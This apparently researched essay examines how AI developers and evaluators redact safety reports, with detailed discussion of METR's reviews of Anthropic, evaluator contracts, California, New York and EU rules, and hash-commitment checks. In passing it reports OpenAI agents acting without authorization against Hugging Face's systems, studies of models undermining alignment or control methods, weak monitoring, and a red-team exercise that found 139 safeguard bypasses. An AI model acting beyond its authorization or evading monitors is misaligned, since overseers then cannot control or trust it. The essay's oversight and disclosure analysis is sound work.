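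Claude began its review by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. First, one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude rated among the most informative about the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior fits what their developer intends. Claude wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

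Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It published the report with the incident still redacted.

The conflict of interest is serious. Mythos 5 was one of the main models under assessment, so it was reviewing evidence about itself. Anthropic had also trained it, chosen its instructions and controlled what the public would see. Training might have made the model favor its developer, or made it produce mild criticism that looks independent. Its agreement with most of the section is therefore weak evidence, because a biased reviewer would very likely have agreed too.

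The criticisms are more credible than the praise. A model biased toward making Claude look safe would have little reason to draw attention to a hidden incident about Claude's alignment, and Anthropic had little to gain from publishing the criticism. Any outside reviewer who reads the incident could also test the criticism of the redaction without trusting the model, by trying to write a harmless summary and judging whether it is informative.

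Such a summary might tell readers what kind of rule the model broke, whether it did so in a test or in real use, how Anthropic found out, and whether the incident affected the risk rating. The online store could similarly disclose that its assistant had once shown an order to the wrong customer, and that a customer rather than the reply filter had caught the mistake. Even a summary like this might be impossible to publish if the basic facts would identify a customer or an unfixed security flaw, and nobody outside can rule that out without reading about the incident.

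Twenty-four minutes may be enough for a model that reads far faster than a person, but readers need to know how much of the material it opened. A search that missed the relevant chat channel would produce an equally confident summary. Claude's review is most useful as a list of leads for a human reviewer to check against the documents.

METR reviewed the same section with more independence and much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed that the risk was probably low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

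Readers learn from that sentence that they should trust the monitoring less than the published examples would justify, though not how much less. Most redaction statements, such as one that calls a cut "material", leave open whether the missing text would raise or lower the reader's confidence. The three reviewers saw only the examples that Anthropic had put in its internal report, so the full record could be better or worse.

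According to the statement at the top of METR's review, Anthropic, which had the right to veto or redact the review, made no redactions to it. Anthropic had cut a good deal from the risk report, though, and someone reading quickly could easily assume the statement covers both documents. Readers of any outside review therefore have to ask what the company removed from its own report as well as what it removed from the review.

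### An assessment with most of the best evidence withheld

Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which Anthropic redacted parts of METR's own text. METR tried to find out how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It did not attack models or test safeguards, as a red team would, and it neither asked for nor received access to the company's unreleased models. The study is relevant to red-team reports because it shows what a careful reviewer can still tell the public when most of the strongest evidence is secret.

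From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

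Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those where someone can define and grade the result. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

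Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information in the assessment, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing text. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts was to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. That reason is commercial and perhaps also about safety, since Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for AI development to slow down.

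#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had also read the private version of the August risk report, so it could compare the two versions on the question it was studying. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

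The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. A reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. If Anthropic had thought errors in either direction equally likely, an estimate just below 2 would have meant nearly an even chance that the true figure was above 2. Since the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, it presumably put the chance lower, but "plausible" still conveys much more doubt than "not yet."

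The difference matters because 2 is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company considers progress dramatically accelerated when two conditions hold. Its models' overall abilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating the work, rather than to more computing power or other resources. Someone who read only the public sentence would have thought the company was below the threshold, when the private one implied it might already have crossed it.

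On the same day, METR published a second document about the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a stock offering filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

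METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Publishing that wording would also have done Anthropic very little harm, because rivals already knew from the public report that AI was speeding up the company's research, and a figure near 2 wouldn't have shown them how to get the same result. There is a much stronger case for withholding the methods and measurements behind the figure.

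#### What the table of evidence preserves

METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR states that this table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that was important for its conclusions. In Milgrom's model of the salesman, buyers could assume the worst about a withheld fact only if they could tell that facts were missing. METR's statement similarly lets readers know that, within the material METR saw, every important redaction is described.

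An auditor of the online store's assistant could organize a table the same way, with a column for the conclusion each item supports. The entries here are invented.

| Evidence | What the auditor can publish | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Count of leaks in 400 attempts | Everything | The assistant leaked in about 3% of attempts |
| Transcripts of the 12 leaks | A general description | Each leak exposed one customer |
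| Logs of real customers' conversations | Only that the logs exist and the auditor read them | No thief appears to have used the flaw |

A reader of this table could accept the first conclusion on the published evidence and treat the last one as the auditor's opinion. If the store later claimed that the logs had never existed, or that the auditor had not relied on them, the table would contradict it. But the table doesn't show how strong the logs are as evidence, since they might cover a year of conversations or a single weekend.

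METR also could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers can still see from a vague description that something is missing, but the description is less useful to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, especially regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. That analysis would be more useful for forecasting the next year than another estimate of the past year.

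#### How much the hidden evidence adds

The main evidence that readers can examine is an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

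Part of this evidence is public only because METR had access, so an outside review can add facts to the public record as well as opinions about facts that stay hidden. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when a model called Mythos was released, and then continued at its old rate. The scores for newer, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

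Mowshowitz reads the assessment as implying that METR's private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, since METR called the redacted evidence more informative. But METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The published analysis is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and after seeing everything, METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The two ranges don't measure quite the same thing, but the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have made METR's estimate much more precise. It may have done more to persuade the team that the acceleration was real and mostly caused by AI.

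Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted assessment. She concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The redacted version was therefore informative enough to support a definite conclusion. However, she relied on the judgment of colleagues she knows, and a reader who doesn't know them might reasonably give their judgment less weight.

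Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. His agreement adds little independent support because he works for the company under review, though it does make it unlikely that METR badly misread the data.

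METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." METR's team was not unanimous, which makes a second opinion more valuable, since another reviewer with the same access might weigh the ambiguous evidence differently. That reviewer, or a parliament requesting the full assessment, could use the table to see which items to ask for.

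## Who decides what is redacted: contracts, laws and parliaments

Anthropic's agreement with METR let Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence and let METR tell readers about the cuts. Developers negotiate such terms separately with each evaluator. A few laws now limit what developers may remove from their own safety documents, but contracts largely govern what they may remove from reports by outsiders.

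### Four powers over an outside report

A developer can hold up to four powers over an evaluator's report. A veto lets it stop publication, a right to redact lets it remove passages, and a right to delay lets it postpone the report. A right to comment lets it read a draft and suggest changes, which the evaluator can refuse.

A developer's veto over publication does little to weaken the evidence from reassuring reports that are published. Suppose again that a thorough outside report is reassuring for 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Blocking every unfavorable report doesn't change those percentages, so a reassuring report is still nine times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one.

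The harm comes from how developers and evaluators may respond to the veto. A developer can commission three reviews and allow only a reassuring one to be published. If the reviewers err independently, an unsafe system then has a 27% chance of getting at least one reassuring report, and the ratio falls from 9 to below 4. Evaluators may also soften a report to get permission to publish it. If they turn half of their unfavorable reports into reassuring ones, the ratio drops to 1.7, and a reader who began 80% sure that the system was safe ends at 87% instead of 97%. Readers can allow for selective publication if they know how many reviews the developer commissioned, but they can't tell from a report whether it was softened.

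How much a right to redact matters depends on the permitted grounds. If a developer may remove only details that would help an attacker, most of a red-team record remains. In METR's November assessment, the ground was any nonpublic information, which covers nearly everything an evaluator learns while working inside a company.

A right to delay publication makes sense when someone can fix the problem that was found. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on September 22, include time to fix findings before publication. But developers replace their models quickly. If a report on Fable 5.1 had been delayed by three months, it would have appeared after the release of Fable 5.2.

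Even a right to comment on a draft can change a report. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had acted without authorization against Hugging Face's systems. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand logs of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on a draft.

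They assured readers that nothing relevant to their conclusions was missing apart from the exclusions they had identified. That assurance doesn't cover changes of emphasis. An auditor of the online store could move the 12 leaks from the opening sentence to an appendix without removing anything, and many readers would miss them. Evaluators can address this by describing the changes they made at a company's request. For its study of four companies earlier in the year, METR wrote that it had made only minor edits during the notice period, to correct errors or add information.

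### The right to tell readers about a cut

An evaluator can have the right to tell readers that the developer removed something, and a separate right to say whether the removal matters. If it has only the first, readers know about the gap but can't judge its importance.

A small cut can matter more than a large one. If an auditor reports "12 leaks in 400 attempts" and the store deletes the 400, readers can't calculate the leak rate. Removing ten pages of similar transcripts might change nothing. An evaluator who can report only large cuts could mention the missing transcripts but not the missing number.

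The right also gives a developer a reason to redact less, since each important redaction comes with an unflattering sentence. This incentive did not prevent the November redactions.

### How the terms have changed since 2025

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this veto in a note on independence. In reply to a question online, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the review had removed: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

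Sato thought the review was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as a formal means of oversight. That defense is fair for a voluntary research report but weaker when a developer uses an evaluation to show that someone is overseeing it. The list is a good model because it shows readers what kind of material is missing without revealing any of it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter written in response to these offers and backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which set out conditions for placing evaluators inside the companies.

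Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time.

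Those precautions have drawbacks. Employees may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two laboratories would do little harm if it applied to individuals, but if it had applied to whole organizations, METR could not have studied four companies together. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

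*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose when it has made substantial cuts.

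Anthropic's reason for approving newcomers' reports is partly convincing, because a firm that misunderstands a test could publish a serious error. But Anthropic could point out the error with only a right to comment, and requiring its approval also lets it block correct reports.

Two retellings of the Reuters story contradict each other about the contracts its reporters saw. Stan writes that one contract lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital writes that some contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's version is much more plausible, since companies worried about leaks would be unlikely to give up control of their secrets.

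METR set out its own approach to risk assessment on October 14, and Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators the next day. Six METR employees would have access much like that of Anthropic's staff, an arrangement Anthropic compared to that of resident bank examiners. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but kept the power to require narrow redactions. Other evaluators receive less access and more limited rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

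The word "narrow" is hard to reconcile with the extent of the November redactions three weeks later. METR had begun that assessment in August, so an earlier agreement may have governed it. Otherwise, "narrow" may describe only the permitted grounds for redaction, which could still cover a lot of text.

OpenAI announced its arrangements in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, and conflicts of interest. A dispute procedure matters because the two sides may sincerely disagree about whether a passage is confidential, and without a procedure the company would probably decide.

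| Arrangement | What the developer may do | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 (2025) | Review and approve the report; redact it | METR disclosed the review and said it had not affected the conclusions |
| METR's approach of October 14, 2026, as applied at Anthropic | Redact nonpublic information | Whether the developer redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on it |
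| Anthropic's terms of October 2026 | For METR, require narrow redactions but not veto a report; for new firms, review and approve reports | Established evaluators choose their own findings and what to publish, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors (November 2026) | Redact confidential information; request delays | That OpenAI made substantial cuts, according to its October reply; for Apollo Research, also the conditions and limits of its work |

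The last entry comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align or control them. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the work's limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. The right covers more than redactions. If OpenAI kept the team from seeing some logs, the published text would have no blacked-out passage to show this, but Apollo Research could still tell readers.

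An evaluator can also announce its plans before it knows the results. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will spend six weeks at the company assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and describes what Transluce expects to publish and under what conditions. If no report appears, readers will know to ask why, whereas a company with a veto over an unannounced review could suppress it without readers noticing.

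Critics object that OpenAI promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He accepts that the program may satisfy an accord that companies signed with the White House, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge of September 12. Limits on access matter to readers as much as limits on publication, because evaluators can't report failures they weren't allowed to see, even if they have complete editorial freedom.

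### What the laws allow developers to remove

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can agree to different terms next time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more durable. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

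New York's legislature first passed the act in June 2025 with its own redaction rule, then rewrote it to follow California's model. The earlier text explicitly gave officials the right to read what a developer had removed.

| Text | Permitted grounds | Duty to explain a cut | Duty to keep the full text | Who may read the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with federal or state law | "describe the character and justification of the redaction" | "retain the unredacted information for five years" | Nobody named in the redaction rule |
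| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy of employees or customers, or information whose release the law restricts | None | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law" |
| EU code of practice | Keeping safeguards effective, or "to protect sensitive commercial information" | None for the public summary | At least 10 years for documentation of the model | The EU's AI Office, which receives the model report without waiting to ask for it |

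California helps readers by requiring a developer that deletes a result to disclose the deletion and describe the kind of material it removed. But this duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction." A company could therefore write "removed for public safety" beside a paragraph and argue that saying more would reveal the hazard, and nobody has to check that claim before publication.

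The rule also covers only redactions, not everything a developer leaves out. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, and a summary omits material without marking where. Suppose the online store were a frontier developer whose private assessment included the sentence "our assistant leaked in 12 of 400 attempts." It would have to justify blacking out the numbers if it published the assessment, but probably wouldn't have to justify a summary that mentioned only "a small number of leaks." A cautious lawyer therefore has some reason to prefer a vague summary to a full document with visible cuts, although the full document is better for readers.

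SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A summary that made a worrying result look reassuring could break that rule even if the developer had a good reason for every omission. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem. Employees are the most likely to know of one, and SB 53 protects those who report certain serious dangers to the authorities.

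The five-year duty to keep the full text helps mainly after something has gone wrong. Without it, a developer could delete the full text and leave an investigator with only the public version. It doesn't help an ordinary reader decide whether to trust the redaction today. New York's original rule would have let two state offices compare the two versions at any time, and a developer that expected this would have had more reason to redact honestly.

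The European code takes this idea furthest. A developer that signs it must give the AI Office its model report by the time it places the model on the market, with no redactions except those national security law requires. Officials can then compare the public summary with the full report, much as a bank's supervisor can. But the AI Office must protect the confidential information it receives, and the code doesn't require it to tell readers whether a removal was material, so Europeans get no redaction statement. In California, the developer gives the public a short explanation, but no official is assured of reading the full text. A law could require both a redaction statement and official access to the full report.

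Unlike the other texts, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires independent audits of large frontier developers every year, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit could answer the question that California's rule leaves open if the auditor compares the public and private texts and publishes the result. Confirming only that the developer had followed its own framework would tell readers little about what it had removed.

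None of these redaction rules governs a report that an outside evaluator writes and publishes. California's rule covers documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law, so a developer that reproduces an evaluator's finding in its own report and blacks out a number has to explain the redaction. But if the developer makes the evaluator delete the same number from the evaluator's website, only their contract determines whether readers learn of the deletion.

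### A parliament asks for the full text

On November 27, 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. The committee had no contract with Anthropic, and none of the laws above gives a foreign parliament a right to a developer's documents.

On December 4, Anthropic refused to provide either the full report or the omitted information separately. Pip White (2026), who heads its business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redactions had removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding this information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. She wrote that the committee was right to examine METR's findings, which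 Anthropic considered serious and broadly agreed with.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking instead for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognized a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinize AI developers. The committee needed evidence to judge the risks to the country, he wrote, and Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of December 5, the deadline had not passed.

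Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure answers most of White's letter. White wrote that she worried rivals would learn how to move faster, but they would not learn this from a document that only the committee had read. Anthropic had already shown the same material to METR's staff, so it evidently accepts that some outsiders can hold it safely.

Anthropic could reply that a parliamentary committee is a riskier reader than METR. METR depends on the companies' trust for its future work and has agreed to let Anthropic redact what METR publishes. A committee has members from competing parties, and parliamentary privilege keeps British courts from punishing it for publishing evidence. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the head of a small American software company who was visiting London, and it published many of them even though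 a Californian court had sealed them. This risk, which White's letter doesn't mention, is a better reason for refusing a confidential copy than the one she gave for refusing the first request.

The same case shows that a committee's power depends on where the people and documents are. Commons committees can order people to produce documents, and the 2018 order had force because the man and his computer were in London. Parliament would find it much harder to enforce an order for records that a company holds in California. Byrne phrased both letters as requests, so Anthropic's answer depends mostly on how much it values its reputation in Britain.

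The two sides could also agree to let the UK AI Security Institute read the full assessment at Anthropic's offices, without copying any of it, and tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. The institute employs specialists and already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, as White noted. The committee would get a second expert opinion, but it still couldn't examine the evidence itself. It would also have to decide whether an institute that depends on companies for access was independent enough.

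A second private reader would not satisfy everyone who wants the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies seldom make standardized claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. The good scores a company reports on alignment tests may only reflect training that taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

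Her argument is strongest for evidence like METR's, which experts interpreted in several ways. A confidential reader can reach a conclusion about such evidence, but other researchers can't challenge the reasoning or improve the method. The argument is weaker for a simple red-team count, which an auditor can confirm using a published rule. Among the reasons for withholding details, it applies most strongly to commercial secrecy, because the public loses evidence so that a company can keep its lead.

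### Governments that withhold findings

Governments might check a developer's redactions, but they also withhold test results themselves. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organization that tests AI systems. The targets included Meta's Llama model, a tool for generating video avatars and a commercial security product. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes a *WIRED* investigation, the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the completed report.

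Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that the government withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the report's treatment of diversity had met resistance. Another theory was that officials had turned their attention to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee recalled that it had been very difficult to publish such studies under President Biden too. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment, so these explanations rest on anonymous accounts.

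None of those explanations involves a hazard or a trade secret. If the attack methods had been too dangerous to print, NIST could have removed them and published the rest, as developers do. Readers would then have learned that participants tried out NIST's own risk framework during the exercise and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. Other testers could have used that criticism, and it would not have helped anyone attack a model. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan that, as The Decoder points out, called for the kind of red teaming described in the unpublished report.

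The public can learn little from the figure of 139 without the number of attempts, the judging rule or the split among the systems. The companies whose products the teams attacked had representatives at the event and may have learned enough to fix them, but their customers did not.

Federal law sets stricter rules for visible redactions by federal agencies than California sets for those by AI developers. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records. The agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and normally has to mark how much it deleted and under which exemption. A requester who disagrees can go to court, where a judge can read the full document in private. Readers of a system card have no comparable right. But the act exempts some internal deliberations, and an agency might argue that these include an unreleased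 draft. The act also helps only people who know that a report exists, and the public learned of this one because people involved talked to a journalist.

In 2026, the White House withheld a set of rules, its voluntary framework for AI security. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported on September 9 that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had asked the administration to publish it. Some companies had already seen the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that these were large companies and that developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. The large companies could therefore start preparing for the review, while smaller competitors could not read about it.

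Keeping the rules secret also weakens every result that depends on them, because readers who hear that a model passed a government review can't tell how demanding the review was. There is a fair reason to withhold the test questions, since a developer who saw them in advance could train a model to pass. That reason doesn't justify withholding which subjects a review covers, who conducts it or what happens when a model fails.

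The coalition had few ways to force publication. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest staff, so if only they held the framework, a request for it would fail. If federal agencies held copies, a requester could at least make them name an exemption and defend it.

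## Technical ways to check a result that stays secret

Contracts and laws determine who may read a withheld result, but everyone else still has to trust those readers. Some technical methods let the public directly check certain facts about a secret result, such as whether the developer changed it later or which model produced it.

### Cryptographic commitments

The simplest method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives an unrelated hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash.

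Suppose the online store wants to keep its leak report secret until every customer is using version 2.2. It joins a long random number to the report, computes the hash of both together and publishes only the hash, which is called a cryptographic commitment. Months later the store publishes the report and the random number, so anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches, the store had this exact text when it published the hash.

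Without the random number, a rival could guess a short report. If the rival expects a sentence like "12 successes in 400 attempts," it can compute the hash for every count from 0 to 400 and see which one matches the published hash. A 256-bit random number prevents this because it has far more possible values than any computer could try.

A matching hash doesn't show that the report is true or complete. The store could have invented the 12 leaks or left out a worse scenario, and the hash would still match. The store could also publish two hashes, one for a report of 12 leaks and one for a report of 2, and later reveal whichever report it prefers. Readers can rule this out only if they know about every hash the store published. They also need someone else's record of the date, because the store could post a hash on its own website in June and date it March.

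Even so, a commitment would strengthen some arrangements that developers already use. Under California's five-year retention rule, an investigator who receives the unredacted text in the fourth year can't tell whether the developer has edited it. If the developer had published a hash of that text with the redacted version, the investigator could check. METR could likewise publish a hash of its full November assessment, so that a parliamentary committee could confirm that any copy it obtained matched the original.

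### Anthropic's hashes of unfixed software flaws

Anthropic used commitments on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described several of them only in general terms in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They published hashes of the reports and working attacks, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it. They also warned that a hash doesn't show what a file contains, and that the files "could be empty."

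The appendix to Anthropic's post lists 15 of these hashes. A copy from July still shows all 15 unopened, but the deadline for a flaw reported on April 7 would not have come until August 20.

Anthropic has revealed many other findings through the public ledger that VulnCheck used to spot overdue disclosures. It had listed 7,349 hashes there by November 2, and it publishes the original document when it reveals a finding. One revealed flaw is in Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer). Amazon's cloud division had described the same flaw in a bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). The hash lets readers check that Anthropic hasn't changed what it wrote about the flaw, but the bulletin is better evidence that the flaw is real.

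That flaw resembles an unnamed one in the April post, but publishing the document behind the ledger entry doesn't let readers check the April hash, because Anthropic computed the two hashes with different versions of the function and from differently organized documents. Anthropic would have to publish the April document to show that the flaws are the same.

The ledger's rules address some weaknesses of a lone hash. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, so it can't quietly drop a finding that turned out badly. Each hashed document includes the severity ratings known at the time. If an outside firm later changes its rating, readers see both the old and the new one. A red team could commit to its severity ratings the same way before the developer can ask it to soften them.

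Anthropic's list of what goes into each document doesn't include a random number. The omission probably does little harm, because the documents contain long descriptions and steps that a stranger would have to guess word for word. A short red-team result would not have that protection.

A more serious gap is that the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date on which it computed or published the hash, so an outsider who wants proof of the date needs a saved copy of the ledger. Another is that Anthropic can mark an entry as withdrawn before revealing it. Readers then see the hash and the date but can't tell whether the finding was a harmless duplicate or an embarrassing mistake. A valid hash also doesn't show that a finding is distinct from others. In November, three of Anthropic's published totals fell because many reported findings had turned out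 to be duplicates, all of which could have had valid hashes.

Hashes also can't show whether the published examples are typical. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" that came with the April announcement. Carlini and colleagues did disclose the size of the search behind one of them, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. Readers need such a count for every example, and a way to check it.

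### Sampling a hidden log

The store can commit to its whole log instead of just its report by building a hash tree. It adds a separate random number to each of the 400 records and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 200 new hashes, and repeats this until one hash is left after nine rounds. The store publishes that final hash, which fixes the content and order of all 400 records.

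An auditor now picks 60 records at random. For each one, the store returns the record, its random number and the few neighboring hashes needed to recompute the final hash. If the recomputed hash matches the one the store committed to, the record was in the log at the time of the commitment. The other 340 records stay hidden.

Suppose 20 of the 400 records are false. The first has a 340 in 400 chance of falling outside the sample, the next has a 339 in 399 chance, and so on down to 321 in 381. Multiplying these chances gives a probability of about 3.6% that the auditor misses all 20, so the probability of opening at least one false record is about 96%.

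The sample is much less likely to catch a small number of false records. The chance of opening at least one is about 56% if 5 records are false and 15% if only one is. A store that had recorded 5 leaks as failures would have reported 12 leaks instead of the true 17, and would escape detection almost half the time. The auditor would need to open about 180 records to have a 95% chance of catching it. If all 60 records in the original sample are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident only that no more than about 18 of the 400 are false.

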